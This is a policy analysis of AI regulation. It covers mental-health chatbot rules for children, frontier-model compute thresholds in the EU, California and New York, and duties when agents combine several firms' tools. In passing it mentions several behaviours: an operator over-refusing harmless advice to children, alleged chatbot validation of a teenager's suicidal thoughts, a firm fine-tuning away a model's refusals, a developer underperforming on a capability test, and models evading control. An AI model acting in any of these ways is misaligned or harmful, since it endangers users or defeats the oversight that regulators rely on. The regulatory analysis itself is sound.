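ZwillGen lists Illinois, Nevada and Utah among the states that have restricted chatbots providing mental health services or therapy. Whether such a rule covers a general assistant depends on what counts as providing therapy. If a company provides therapy only when it offers or advertises a counselling service, a therapy app is covered and a general assistant usually is not. If a conversation can amount to therapy whatever the product's label, the assistant is covered whenever it treats a user as a counsellor would. An inspector can check advertising quickly, but applying the broader test requires someone to read conversations and decide where comfort ends and treatment begins.

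The narrower test, which covers only counselling apps, misses people who turn to a general assistant when they are unwell. The privacy committee cites OpenAI data suggesting that roughly 560,000 weekly ChatGPT users may show signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. The data don't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms or that these users wanted therapy.

Adam's Law uses the broader test for children. An operator must take reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from "attempting to diagnose or treat" a child's physical, mental or behavioural health, unless the chatbot is designed for those purposes and regulated by the FDA as a medical device. The restriction therefore covers general assistants that meet the companion definition, while a specialised product can gain an exemption through review. By contrast, American device law currently lets most general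 chatbots answer health questions without review.

The exception will help few products at first because the FDA has authorised little generative AI. It is also awkwardly drafted. It refers to FDA regulation under both the device statute and HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy of health records, but HIPAA does not regulate medical devices. A developer with a cleared product could reasonably be unsure what else it has to show.

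The word "treat" is harder to apply. If a 15-year-old tells an assistant that exams are keeping them awake, the assistant might suggest a regular bedtime, teach a breathing exercise or work through the anxious thoughts over several weeks. Working through the thoughts looks like treatment and suggesting a bedtime doesn't, but the statute draws no line between them. A cautious operator might refuse all three, and a child with nobody else to ask would lose harmless advice. The law does permit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and it requires the assistant to refer a child in crisis to a helpline. Explicitly permitting ordinary sleep and stress advice as well would make the restriction easier to follow. The restriction protects adults only if an operator applies the children's safeguards to everyone instead of determining users' ages.

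### Should general assistants be exempt?

The case for exempting general-purpose chatbots rests mainly on the duties the law would impose on them. The two-hour limit in Adam's Law applies to all the time a child spends chatting with an operator's companion chatbots, whatever the topic. Nearly all the time spent on an app that plays a romantic partner is companionship, but a child who spends 90 minutes on a history essay with a general assistant has only half an hour left for mathematics, without having sought companionship from it. Parents can change the limit only through a linked account, so it most affects children whose parents never set one up.

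Memory raises the same difficulty. In a companion app, it helps create the impression of a friend who knows the user. O'Leary argues that in ChatGPT it also lets teenagers continue long projects without starting over, and helps the system recognise worrying patterns. She is defending her employer's product, but the point about projects is sound. She also says that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT turn to it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. That figure supports her case less, because a teenager who asks about algebra can also ask about loneliness in the same week.

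An outright ban would fit general assistants worse than a time limit does. California's AB 1064, a 2025 bill, would have prohibited offering children any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it was so broad that it might have effectively banned children from using conversational bots (DLA Piper, 2025). A model that can discuss almost anything can foreseeably say something harmful, and testing could not prove otherwise.

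Industry groups did not reject regulation altogether. CalChamber's *AB 2023 (Wicks, Bauer Kahan) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a coalition letter on a bill that ran parallel to Adam's Law, calls that bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposes it unless legislators amend it. According to the privacy committee, the coalition complained that Adam's Law itself would impose prescriptive and burdensome duties, and another group complained that the costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

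One objection to exempting chatbots by purpose is that people also use them for other purposes. Adam Raine, the Californian teenager after whom the law is named, died by suicide at 16 in April 2025. According to the California State Senate's *Letter to Colleague SB 243* (2025), he first used ChatGPT for homework, and the conversations became more personal over time. His family's lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking help. An exemption for homework helpers would have covered ChatGPT when he began using it, and its label did not change afterwards.

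The privacy committee lists eight cases in which people allege that a chatbot contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. Six involve ChatGPT and two involve Character.AI, a dedicated companion service. The list suggests that serious harm is not confined to companion apps, although these are allegations, and ChatGPT has so many users that the count cannot show which product is more dangerous. The attorneys general of 42 states apparently held the same view, since they sent a joint letter in December 2025 to makers of both companion apps and general-purpose chatbots, including Replika, Character Technologies, OpenAI and Google.

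An exemption for general-purpose chatbots would also affect which chatbots young people use. Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18 after several lawsuits. Some of those users presumably still wanted someone to talk to, and a general assistant was the obvious substitute. If the law regulated only dedicated companions, each new restriction on them would make general assistants more attractive to both users and developers.

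Both arguments have merit because they concern different duties. A rule against telling a child that the chatbot loves them would barely affect a homework helper, which never needs to say so. Nor would a crisis protocol, which matters wherever a child might mention suicide. A daily time limit or a ban on memory, however, would interfere with everything else the assistant does. A drafter could therefore apply duties about what the chatbot says to every assistant open to children, and reserve limits on time and memory for products with companion features, such as a romantic persona or unprompted messages about the user's feelings. If a general assistant added such a persona, the limits would apply only to conversations with that persona.

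California moved partly in this direction while the bill was in progress. Unless a parent agreed otherwise, the June version of SB 1119 required a setting that deleted a child's conversations within 48 hours. The final law dropped that requirement. It lets users aged 16 and 17 have memory by default if the operator adds effective safeguards, and it exempts chatbots that employers provide only for work. Time spent on the history essay still counts towards the two hours.

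Setting the limits by feature would require operators to keep the companion persona separate from the rest of the assistant. Raine's conversations show that this will not always work, because he did not select a companion mode. For protection, a child who drifts from homework into confiding would have to rely mostly on the duties that apply to every conversation. A legislature that narrows the time limits should therefore be strict about testing the crisis protocol in long conversations that begin on another topic.

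## Frontier models: regulating the model, the product or the company

Laws on the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, apply according to how much computing went into training the model, how general the model is and, in some cases, how large its developer is. They mostly avoid the question of whether a chatbot is a companion or a homework helper. Adding features to a product or excluding uses in its terms of service changes none of the facts these laws depend on. But drafters then have to specify what counts as one model, whose computing counts towards it and when the counting stops, and developers may try to avoid the rules by repackaging their models around those definitions.

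### The definitions in the EU, California and New York

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a formula for estimating it for many large language models. The developer multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by six. Suppose Fir, an invented developer, trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. That takes about 3 × 10²⁵ (30 trillion trillion) operations.

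In the EU, this puts Fir's model in the most heavily regulated class. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The model's provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³, as a guide to whether a model that generates language, images or video is general-purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave that figure in July.

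Fir's model would fall outside the two main American state laws, whose thresholds are ten times the EU's higher one. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* define a frontier model in almost the same words.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
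| Size of the company | Not part of the test | Heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue, including affiliates | Same as California |
| Can an authority add a model below the threshold? | Yes, the Commission can designate it | No | No |
| Can a developer contest the classification of a model above it? | Yes, by showing that the model poses no systemic risk | No procedure for this | No procedure for this |
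| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Enacted September 2025 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The EU has begun to enforce its rules. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. New York's governor signed the current version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

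Under both American laws, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model. A "large" developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The laws define this as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition is partly based on function, because it covers only harm the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with certain weapons, acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control. Naming functions here leaves less room for repackaging, because the functions determine what a developer must look for, not whether the law applies to its model.

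These rules also depend on function because they cover only general models. The European Commission says a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The American laws cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general output. Excluding transcription models is sensible, but a model trained only on biological sequences would probably also fall outside the American laws, however much computing it used, even if it could help someone design a pathogen. To cover such models, a legislature needs a separate rule that names their function.

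Thresholds based on compute leave four boundary problems, which the EU and the two states handle differently.

| Problem | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model distilled from a larger one | The larger model's training does not count, but the Commission can designate the smaller model | Covered only if the smaller model passes 10²⁶ itself |
| A model changed by another firm | The firm normally becomes a provider if the change uses over a third of the original compute | Earlier training counts towards the model's total, but perhaps not towards the firm's |
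| Tools or longer reasoning added after training | Outside the compute count, but inside the risk assessment for models already in the top class | A new report if the result is a "substantially modified version" |
| Several models sold as one service | Each model counts separately | Each model counts separately |

### Distilled models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, often by using the larger model's answers as training data. The smaller model can keep much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, suggest that building on other models in ways like this helps explain how the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved high performance so quickly and cheaply. They warn that training compute may soon be a poor proxy for risk. The technical point holds even though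 Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the EU regulates models, supported the paper.

Suppose a second invented firm, Hazel, distils Fir's model. Generating answers with Fir's model takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and training on them takes 6 × 10²⁴. Under the European Commission's guidelines, Hazel counts both figures but not the 3 × 10²⁵ operations that Fir spent. Its total is 8 × 10²⁴, just below the EU threshold.

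If Hazel had instead generated five times as many answers and kept only the best fifth, it would also have to count the compute used to generate the discarded ones. Its total would then be 1.6 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. But the guidelines exclude compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, so publishing the answers would bring the total down to 6 × 10²⁴ without changing the model. The count reflects how Hazel made the model, but is only a loose measure of what the model can do.

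The Commission can fill this gap by designating a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Someone first has to notice and test the model, and the AI Act gives part of that job to a scientific panel, which can alert the Commission.

The guidelines are less clear about what happens when Fir distils its own model. They treat a model that its provider develops further after the main training run as the same model, and list distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary. On that reading, Fir's smaller version would inherit the larger one's classification. But the annex to the guidelines leaves out the compute used to train the parent, even where the parent and the new model are the same. The Commission should state whether a provider's own distilled models inherit the classification.

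New York initially addressed distillation directly but later dropped the provision. The original bill on the New York State Senate's website covered any model a developer produced by distilling a frontier model. The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered such a model only if distilling it cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The 2026 amendment replaced the definitions with ones that do not mention distillation, and California's definitions do not mention it either.

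The $5 million floor was reasonable, since it spared students and small firms that make minor copies. A regulator would still have had trouble proving where a model came from. The developer might deny using a frontier model, and the best evidence would often be in the usage records of the company whose model it copied.

### Models changed by another firm

Hazel might instead train Fir's model further. Under the guidelines, Hazel becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Fir's model, a third is 10²⁵ operations. If Hazel does not know and cannot estimate how much compute Fir used, it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead, which for a model with systemic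 risk is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

A firm that passes this test with an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the firm takes on all the duties that apply to such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

The one-third test works best for detecting a large change in general ability, and it can miss a small change that matters a great deal for safety. Suppose Hazel trains Fir's model to stop refusing dangerous requests and uses 3 × 10²³ operations, or 1% of the original compute. The new version has lost its safeguards, but the change is too small to count as significant under the test. The guidelines allow another conclusion because they describe the test as only "indicative". The European Commission's *General FAQ* is less carefully worded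 and says that firms become providers "specifically when" they exceed one-third.

Successive changes to a model raise the same difficulty as the New York City hiring rule that applies to each score separately. If three firms in turn each add a fifth of the original compute, none reaches the threshold, although together they have added three-fifths. The guidelines do not explain how to treat such a series of changes.

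Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check on whether a modification introduces a new risk or worsens an existing one. They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model. If the modified version gives harmful advice, an investigator can put the same question to the original to see whether the fault was already there. Their test would catch a firm that removes safeguards using little compute. It would also require many small firms to judge risks when they now only need to calculate compute, so the scan would have to be short for routine changes.

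The American laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ threshold, so a developer can't avoid it by dividing its own training into stages. The rule works less well when two companies share the training. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁵, the finished model has passed 10²⁶, but neither company has used that much computing itself. The laws define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use". A court might attribute the whole total to the second company, since it produced the finished model, and the legislatures could settle the matter by writing that rule into the laws.

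Firms that do not modify the model are easier to classify. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers in New York. Article 25 of the AI Act separately determines whether such a firm acquires duties for a high-risk system.

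### Tools and longer reasoning

A developer can also make a finished model more capable without training it again. It can let the model search the web and run code, or give it more time to reason about each question and check several possible answers. These steps do not change the model's parameters, so they add nothing to the training compute. Reinforcement learning, which developers often use to teach a model to reason well, does change the parameters, and both American laws expressly count the compute it uses.

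The provider of a model in the EU's top class must keep assessing systemic risk for as long as the model exists, so this duty already covers an upgrade that lets the model operate other software. The European Commission also asks providers who contest their classification for information about expected tool use. But if a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the compute threshold, gains the same upgrade, its compute count doesn't change, and only a designation can bring it into the class.

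California and New York require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, but neither state defines the phrase. A large developer must explain in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial, so in practice it sets its own criteria. That may be tolerable for a law that mainly requires disclosure, because outsiders can read the framework and complain if the criteria are too lax. A law that required approval before release would need an external standard, such as a fixed set of tests that the developer repeats whenever it adds tools or raises the limit on reasoning time.

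### Several models in one service

A single chatbot may send each question to whichever of several models suits it best. If it uses three models, each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, their combined compute of 1.8 × 10²⁵ exceeds the EU threshold, but none of them exceeds it alone. The guidelines add up the compute only when a developer merges the models' parameters into a single model.

Adding the figures together would not help much. A service that picks one of three middling models for each question is no more capable than the best of them, whereas models that check and correct each other's work may achieve more together than any one could alone. A regulator can test the service to find out which is the case. Misuse presents the same problem, since a user can split a harmful task among several models so that no single provider sees all of it.

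The guidelines do at least prevent a company from avoiding the duties for models by building its model into a product. If a company builds its own general-purpose model into a chatbot and offers it in the EU, it has placed the model on the market and must meet the duties for models as well as any for systems. If a foreign developer has clearly barred the use of its model in the EU and another firm builds it into a European service anyway, that firm counts as the model's provider. Each model therefore has a provider responsible for it, but there may be no one responsible for how several models behave together.

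The American laws exclude harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. This protects a developer whose model only drafted an email used in someone else's attack. But when several models each cause a modest part of the harm, every developer could argue that its model's contribution was immaterial. Drafters could prevent this by making the test whether the model's contribution was material either alone or together with the other components.

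### One model sold as two products

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

A test applied to the model gives the same result for both products because they share the same training. Fable's safeguards would not change its classification in the EU, because the European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the systemic-risk class. A provider can still rely on them to show that it is reducing the risk.

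Product tests can give different results for Fable and Mythos. If an examiner asks each product to find a way into a company's network, Fable may refuse and Mythos may help, because finding such weaknesses is part of its customers' work. A law that based duties on what users can obtain from a product would then treat Mythos as more dangerous.

Both answers are useful because they concern different harms. Someone who steals the model's parameters gets the same model whichever product the company was selling, without any safeguards that run as separate software. The duty to guard the parameters should therefore attach to the model. But members of the public use the model through Fable, so a test of how easily they could misuse it has to include Fable's safeguards. For Mythos, the risk of misuse depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic checks applicants, which no test of the software can measure.

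If a law covered only products, a developer could submit a restricted version of a model for testing while its own staff used an unrestricted one. California and New York guard against this by requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally. The published reports these states require must give a model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions, but the laws do not say whether two products built on one model need separate reports. One report would be enough if it set out the safeguards and conditions of access for each product.

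### Companies, models or uses

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating frontier AI companies, instead of individual models, in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. The boundary problems strengthen the case for this approach. If the law covers Fir as a company, it no longer matters whether Fir's distilled model is a new model, or whether added tools make an old one substantially different. Companies also take many of the relevant precautions across the whole organisation, not separately for each release, such as securing offices and networks, investigating incidents and deciding who may use an unreleased model.

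A company might also split itself up to stay under a revenue threshold. California and New York address this by counting the revenue of all affiliates under common control. If a developer earns $400 million a year and its parent earns another $200 million, the developer is over the $500 million threshold.

Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment to the act replaced a test based on compute with one based on revenue. The earlier version covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Alston & Bird. Suppose a startup spends $150 million to train a frontier model and earns $20 million from customers. The old test would have covered it as a large developer. Under the new test, it must still publish a basic report and disclose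 safety incidents, but it doesn't need a framework for catastrophic risk. Spending on compute is more closely tied to what creates the risk, and an auditor can check it about as easily as revenue.

Even a better company test would miss Hazel if Hazel produced a dangerous model cheaply. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53's opening findings, which state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". But if the legislature waits, Hazel could release its model for anyone to download before the next session.

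Model thresholds let a developer know early whether it is covered. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, and to consider whether developers can determine their status before training, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. A developer has to reserve the processors in advance, and the EU requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold.

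Compute is hard for outsiders to verify because they rarely see a developer's records. The European Commission also accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so a provider could report 9 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold, when it actually used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

The more serious objection to model thresholds is that they become outdated. In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models were likely to cross the EU threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it despite calls from experts and governments. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) had reported, citing an internal note seen by MLex, that the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, with work on the criteria for systemic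 risk ranked lower.

That order of priorities is questionable. Raising the threshold would exclude models that are no longer exceptional, but it would also exclude more of the distilled models and others that achieve high capability with little compute. The Commission can cover those models only by designating them, and providers will find designations easier to predict and accept if the criteria are clear.

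A third approach is to regulate uses. The same model can plan a dinner and write an attack on a hospital's computers. A rule on such attacks applies regardless of who trained the model or how many operations the training took, so it covers Hazel's cheap copy and the service with three models without a special clause. It also leaves harmless uses alone, which was the original appeal of function-specific rules.

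Rules on use are less effective against the gravest harms, though, because they apply late. Someone prepared to build a biological weapon is already breaking the law in most countries, and one more prohibition is unlikely to stop them. An accident can also happen inside the developer's laboratory before the model has any customers. Rules on use work much better for hiring or lending, where an authority can identify the employer or bank and correct an unfair decision afterwards.

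A law can use different triggers for different duties. It can require security and internal oversight at companies that spend heavily on training, tests for dangerous capabilities on each model, and safeguards against misuse in each product. To cover a small developer with an unusually capable model, the law could also require a short standard test for every general model above a lower compute threshold. If a model scored as high as those in the top class, the same duties would apply. The test would cost little compared with training, but a developer that wanted a low score might not try hard to bring out what its model can do, so the regulator would need the right to repeat the test itself.

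## Agents assembled from several firms' parts

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling other software, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment service. The user states the goal, and the agent picks its tools as it works. Together, the agent and its tools may perform a regulated function, such as a credit assessment, that no supplier has put on the market. A developer can test its own model, but not every combination that customers will make with it.

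Assembling an agent from several firms' parts is a form of unbundling, though usually nobody planned it. When the shop camera company divided its product among several firms, an inspector could collect the parts and see how they fitted together. But an agent joins its parts only after someone types a request, and the combination may last less than a minute. Meyers and colleagues, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, note that a supply chain may exist for only a single request. Shared protocols make such combinations easier. In a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, Nugteren cites Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which let agents work across providers.

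By late 2026 such agents were on sale to the general public, including OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse. Suppose a personal agent had ten million users, and one in a thousand ran a small business and used the agent once a month to decide whether to give a customer credit. Those business owners would make 10,000 credit assessments a month without ever having bought a credit-scoring product. Under the AI Act, a furniture seller who asks the agent which customers may pay in instalments is a deployer, but someone who asks it whether to lend money to a cousin is not, because that use is personal.

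### A loan application

Juniper, an invented lender with four employees, uses a general agent from another invented firm, Larch, which built it on Fir's model. A warehouse worker applies to Juniper for a loan of €8,000 over three years. An employee asks the agent whether she is likely to repay it, and the agent takes four steps:

1. It calls a bank data tool, which shows that she takes home €2,400 a month and spends €2,050, leaving €350.
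2. It calls a calculator, which puts the repayments at €254 a month with 9% interest. She would have €96 to spare.
3. It calls a search tool with her employer's name and finds a news report that a company of that name is insolvent.
4. It concludes that she will probably lose her job and recommends a refusal.

The insolvent company is a different one with the same name as the applicant. Every tool worked correctly, since the bank figures and the arithmetic were right and the news report was genuine. The agent made the mistake when it connected the report with the applicant.

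The firms also have different relationships with one another. Juniper subscribes to the bank data service and connected it to the agent. Larch has a contract with the search company. The agent found the calculator in a public directory of tools, so neither Juniper nor Larch has a contract with the calculator's owner.

| Firm | What it knows | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Fir, the model developer | How the model does on general tests | The model's training and updates |
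| Larch, the agent provider | The request, the tools called and the answer, if it keeps them | Which tools the agent may use and which requests it refuses |
| Bank data service | That Juniper asked for this person's transactions | Which data it releases, and to whom |
| Search company | That somebody searched for a company name | Which results it returns |
| Calculator's owner | A loan amount, an interest rate and a term | The formula |
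| Juniper | The applicant, the reason for the request and the decision | Whether to use the agent, check its answer and grant the loan |

Only Larch and Juniper can see that a credit assessment took place, and Larch's staff may never look. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a journal article on dividing duties among AI firms, builds on principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In this case, these principles point to different firms. Larch has the most control over the agent and the most technical capability, while Juniper benefits from the assessment and can best foresee it. But the AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk system to one provider.

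### Who becomes the provider

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent built to process invoices and reconcile accounts becomes high-risk if it also assesses individuals' creditworthiness, which is a listed high-risk use. They find that most agents have much the same architecture, so an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people it affects.

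The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. On its page *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are enough to cover them, but calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Under paragraph 12 of the Commission's draft guidelines, whether the agent is high-risk depends first on how Larch advertises it. If Larch offers the agent for any task and excludes nothing, as Alder did, the agent is high-risk from the start and Larch is its provider. If Larch consistently excludes credit decisions, as Cedar did, Article 25(1) determines whether Juniper becomes the provider instead.

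| What Juniper does | If Larch's agent is already high-risk | If Larch has excluded high-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name on the agent | Juniper becomes the provider | No effect |
| Substantially modifies the agent | Juniper becomes the provider if the agent remains high-risk | No effect, unless the change also gives it a high-risk purpose |
| Gives the agent a new purpose that is high-risk | May count as a substantial modification | Juniper becomes the provider |

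A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the assessed purpose. According to the law firm Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI*, an agent's choice of tools from a documented catalogue is unlikely to be a substantial modification, provided the assessment covered such choices. The calculator from the public directory is harder to defend, because Larch could not have tested a tool it didn't know about. But Article 25(1) transfers duties to a person who makes a change, and the agent added the calculator, rather than Larch or Juniper.

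The rule on new purposes raises a similar difficulty. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) analyses recruitment examples that closely resemble Juniper's case. If Larch has excluded credit decisions, Juniper might still come to use the agent for them in at least three ways.

- **A standing procedure.** Juniper writes a standard prompt, connects the bank data tool and runs every application through the agent. This is a new purpose, and Juniper becomes the provider. CERRE reaches that result for a company that builds a CV filter on a general-purpose system.
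- **Occasional help.** Juniper's employees assess applications themselves, but one of them sometimes has the agent summarise bank statements or compare two applicants. CERRE finds the equivalent case in a personnel department unclear, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers.
- **An open-ended instruction.** An employee tells the agent to deal with the morning's email. It finds the loan application, assesses it and drafts a refusal, although nobody at Juniper chose to use it for credit. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from an agent's own behaviour.

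Juniper should not escape responsibility in the email case. It gave an agent access to a mailbox that it knew received loan applications, and the refusal harms the applicant only if Juniper sends it. A drafter could provide that a business adopts a purpose when it relies on an agent's output for that purpose, whatever the original instruction was. Juniper would then be responsible if it sent the refusal, but not if an employee noticed the draft and deleted it.

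Some legal writers go further and doubt the Act's roles altogether. *Mind The Gap* (2026) concludes that the separation between provider and deployer "collapses" when a deployer takes a freely available model, adds software that lets it act in repeated steps, and gives it access to a live database. That seems too strong. A company that builds an agent this way has developed an AI system, and the Act already makes it the provider if it puts the system into service under its own name. The harder problem is that the rules can make a company like Juniper the provider when it has built almost nothing.

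### A provider that cannot do the work

As provider, Juniper would need a risk management system, technical documentation, logs, human oversight and evidence that the agent is accurate. It would also have to put the agent through a conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Its four employees cannot inspect Fir's model or Larch's software for planning the agent's steps, and they may not know which search company Larch uses.

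Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that software suppliers in the United States have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users, which works badly when those users lack practical control. But they also explain that a model developer such as Fir can't manage all the risk itself, because it cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once somebody combines its model with particular tools in a particular setting.

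Article 25(2) requires the original provider to cooperate with the new one. As Gardhouse and colleagues describe the 2026 amendment, Larch would have to supply enough technical documentation for Juniper to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But Larch has no such duty if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system.

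Under this exception, the exclusion that keeps Larch's agent outside the high-risk category (paragraph 12) can also relieve Larch of the duty to help a customer who ignores that exclusion. Juniper would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needed. There is some logic to this, since Juniper did what Larch told it not to do. But the applicant who loses the loan had no part in that agreement.

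Larch may also never learn what happened. CERRE finds nothing in the Act that directly requires a customer who modifies a system to notify the original provider, and it doubts that a provider with many customers could monitor everything they do. Monitoring is more feasible for an agent than for a downloadable model, because Larch's software must process each request to decide which tools to call. The software could automatically flag a request to assess a borrower, without an employee reading Juniper's other messages.

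Article 25(4), which has no such exception, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with every third party whose tools, services or components the system uses. The agreement must set out what information and help the third party will give. The Act exempts third parties that supply their components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. A web service that charges nothing is usually not open-source, so the calculator's owner would probably not qualify. Read literally, the article would require Juniper to have a contract with the calculator's owner, a firm it had never heard of, before the agent could use the calculator to work out a monthly repayment.

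In the email case, there may be no provider of a high-risk system. Larch excluded the use, Juniper can say it never adopted that use, and the other firms sold only a model or a tool. Data protection law still covers the applicant's bank records, but none of the six firms would have had to test whether the agent could tell one employer from another.

### CERRE's proposals and the Commission's guidelines

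Meyers and colleagues proposed in November 2025 that EU law should stop favouring one arrangement of firms over another without good reason, a principle they call "value-chain neutrality". They would keep one party mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, so that several firms don't repeat the same checks. Once the product is on sale, every firm would have to ensure that the others had the information they needed to meet their duties and deal with incidents. They also want the industry to build a shared database of AI incidents, like those in aviation and cybersecurity.

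An incident database could help Juniper if another lender had already reported that an agent confused two employers. The wider duty is harder to enforce, because if six firms must all share information, each can claim that another held the important piece. Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that the current rules on monitoring after sale do not specify what happens to a firm that fails to provide information. They suggest a way to settle such disputes.

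CERRE published two further papers in June 2026. In one of them, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) concludes that written agreements are infeasible for tools that an agent finds while it runs. He recommends that firms share information through their existing contracts instead. Juniper would then ask Larch for the information it needed, and Larch would ask Fir and the search company.

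Suppose 1,000 lenders use Larch's agent in the same way as Juniper. If each lender needed an agreement with all five suppliers, there would be 5,000 agreements. Schnurr's approach would reduce that to 2,002, because each lender would need agreements only with Larch and the bank data service, and Larch would need one each with Fir and the search company. The calculator's owner would have no agreements, which matters little because anyone can check a calculator's results. It would matter if the agent had found a tool that rated borrowers.

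Schnurr would also let suppliers exempt themselves from Article 25(4) by ruling out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and accepted it. This is reasonable for a search company that serves millions of customers. But it would also remove Larch's remaining duty to help Juniper, and Larch would then have no reason to request information from Fir or the search company.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the project behind the June papers, and Microsoft sells general-purpose systems that would benefit from such an exclusion. Schnurr's practical objection to thousands of contracts is still sound. A better compromise would let a supplier exclude high-risk uses only if its product did not choose or coordinate other firms' tools. The search company could then rely on its terms, but Larch could not.

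The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will explain in more detail when each of the three circumstances in Article 25(1) applies. Its list of planned guidance, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, has another entry for substantial modification. CERRE wants the guidance to cover purposes that emerge from an agent's behaviour, and to explain whether a supplier that has excluded high-risk uses under Article 25(2) still has duties under Article 25(4).

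Legislators considered a stricter approach while amending the Act. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties*, reported in March that European Parliament officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. Such a duty on Fir would help with questions about the model, but it would not have prevented the mistake about the employer, which depended on how Larch's agent used a search result.

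### Four remedies

A drafter can place duties on whoever coordinates the tools, require firms to pass on information, require checks on the agent's actions before they take effect, or require logs. Each remedy would affect the loan applicant differently.

| Remedy | Who has the duty | Effect on the loan application | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on the coordinator | Larch | Larch tests credit requests or blocks them | Users who run their own agents |
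| Duties to pass on information | Every supplier with a contract | Juniper learns that company searches can confuse names | Tools found while the agent runs |
| Checks at the point of action | Juniper, and the services that carry out the action | An employee sees the news report before the refusal goes out | Hurried or careless approval |
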